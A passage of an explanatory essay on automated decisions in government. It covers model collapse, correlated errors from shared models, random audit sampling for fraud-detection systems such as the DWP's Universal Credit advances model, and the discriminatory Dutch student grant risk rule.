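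Keeping real data largely prevents this. In Shumailov's experiment, the models deteriorated much less when each round of training included a tenth of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year that errors stay within a limit if developers add generated text to the original data instead of replacing the original data with it. Public offices usually buy language models rather than train them, so the collapse is mainly a problem for suppliers. It would also matter to an agency that adapted a model to its own past decisions after AI had begun to write most of them.

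If many bodies rely on the same model, they may also mistake its repeated answers for independent confirmation. Suppose three offices each wrongly reject 5 per cent of the same applicants. If their mistakes are independent, only about one applicant in 8,000 gets three wrong rejections (0.05³). If all three use one model and it makes the same mistake each time, the figure is one in 20. Each office might then take the other two rejections as evidence that its own was right.

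Using a simplified model of hiring, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that sharing an algorithm can make organisations' decisions worse overall, even when it is more accurate than what each would use by itself. Connor Toups and colleagues found in 2023 that commercial services for recognising text, speech and images often all failed on the same inputs, and that this shared failure seldom became rarer as individual services improved. Their study did not cover government decisions. Nobody appears to have counted how many people have been wrongly refused by several public bodies because those bodies used the same model.

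### Checking some cases at random

An agency can break these loops by checking some cases that its model did not select. If the housing office investigates a random sample of unflagged claims, it learns how much fraud the model misses. Reassessing a random sample of refusals would also reveal wrong ones that nobody appealed.

Checking a sample of unflagged claims takes fairly little staff time. If the office checks 1,000 of its 98,000 unflagged claims and each check takes two hours, the work takes 2,000 hours, or slightly more than one person's working year. If 2 per cent of the sample turns out to be fraudulent, the true rate among unflagged claims is probably between about 1.1 and 2.9 per cent.

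If one claim in a hundred has a shared lease, this sample would contain only about ten families with one. The office could instead check 200 of the 980 unflagged shared leases and 800 of the other claims. In the overall estimate, each checked shared lease would count as about five claims and each other checked claim as about 121. Ensign and colleagues use the same kind of weighting. It works here because every claim now has some chance of being selected.

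The larger burden of random fraud checks may fall on families. Investigators in Amsterdam could demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes, and a random check would put innocent families through this with no reason to suspect them. An office could reduce the burden by starting with records it already holds. Reviewing refusals at random puts no burden on families and may get some of them the money they were owed.

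Valdrighi and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs no extra investigations. Their method assumes nearly the worst about the unseen cases, within a range the agency considers plausible. In a simulated lending market, it performed almost as well as training with every outcome known. But the method works better when the range is narrower, and a random sample is the most dependable way to narrow it.

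Some governments already make random checks. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag risky requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the model learned from historical claims and fraud referrals, so it began with selective labels. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that caseworkers also examined a random sample in 2024–25, and that the model was about three times as good at finding fraud risk as random selection. This is some evidence that the model does more than repeat old suspicions, but only if the caseworkers didn't know which requests it had flagged. The ratio doesn't show how many of the flagged people were honest. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that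 the model's direct savings were small, at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that officials rejected.

DWP was testing its own system, so it had a reason to hope for a good result. The American food stamp program has more independent checks. Each state must review a random sample of households that receive the benefit and a separate sample of those it has refused or cut off, and federal staff repeat some of the reviews. For AI systems, an audit office could draw the sample, hide the model's scores from the reviewers, and publish the results.

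Rule-based systems need random checks less for this purpose. An income formula doesn't change when officials find more fraud in one district, so its own results can't gradually distort it. But people can still create a feedback loop around a fixed rule if they investigate only the cases it selects and treat the fraud they find as proof that it selects well.

A fixed rule can also be unfair from the start. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student grants agency used one to decide whom to check for improper grants. The rule gave higher risk scores to younger students, those in vocational education and those who lived near their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that this indirectly discriminated against students with a non-European migration background, and that nobody noticed for over ten years. The agency had scored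 more than 350,000 students. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues tested a program that looks for unequally treated groups without ethnicity data. It picked out a group of students who were more often in vocational education and lived close to their parents, traits that largely repeated the rule's own criteria. The auditors could link that group to migration background only because the national statistics office had supplied figures that the agency did not hold.
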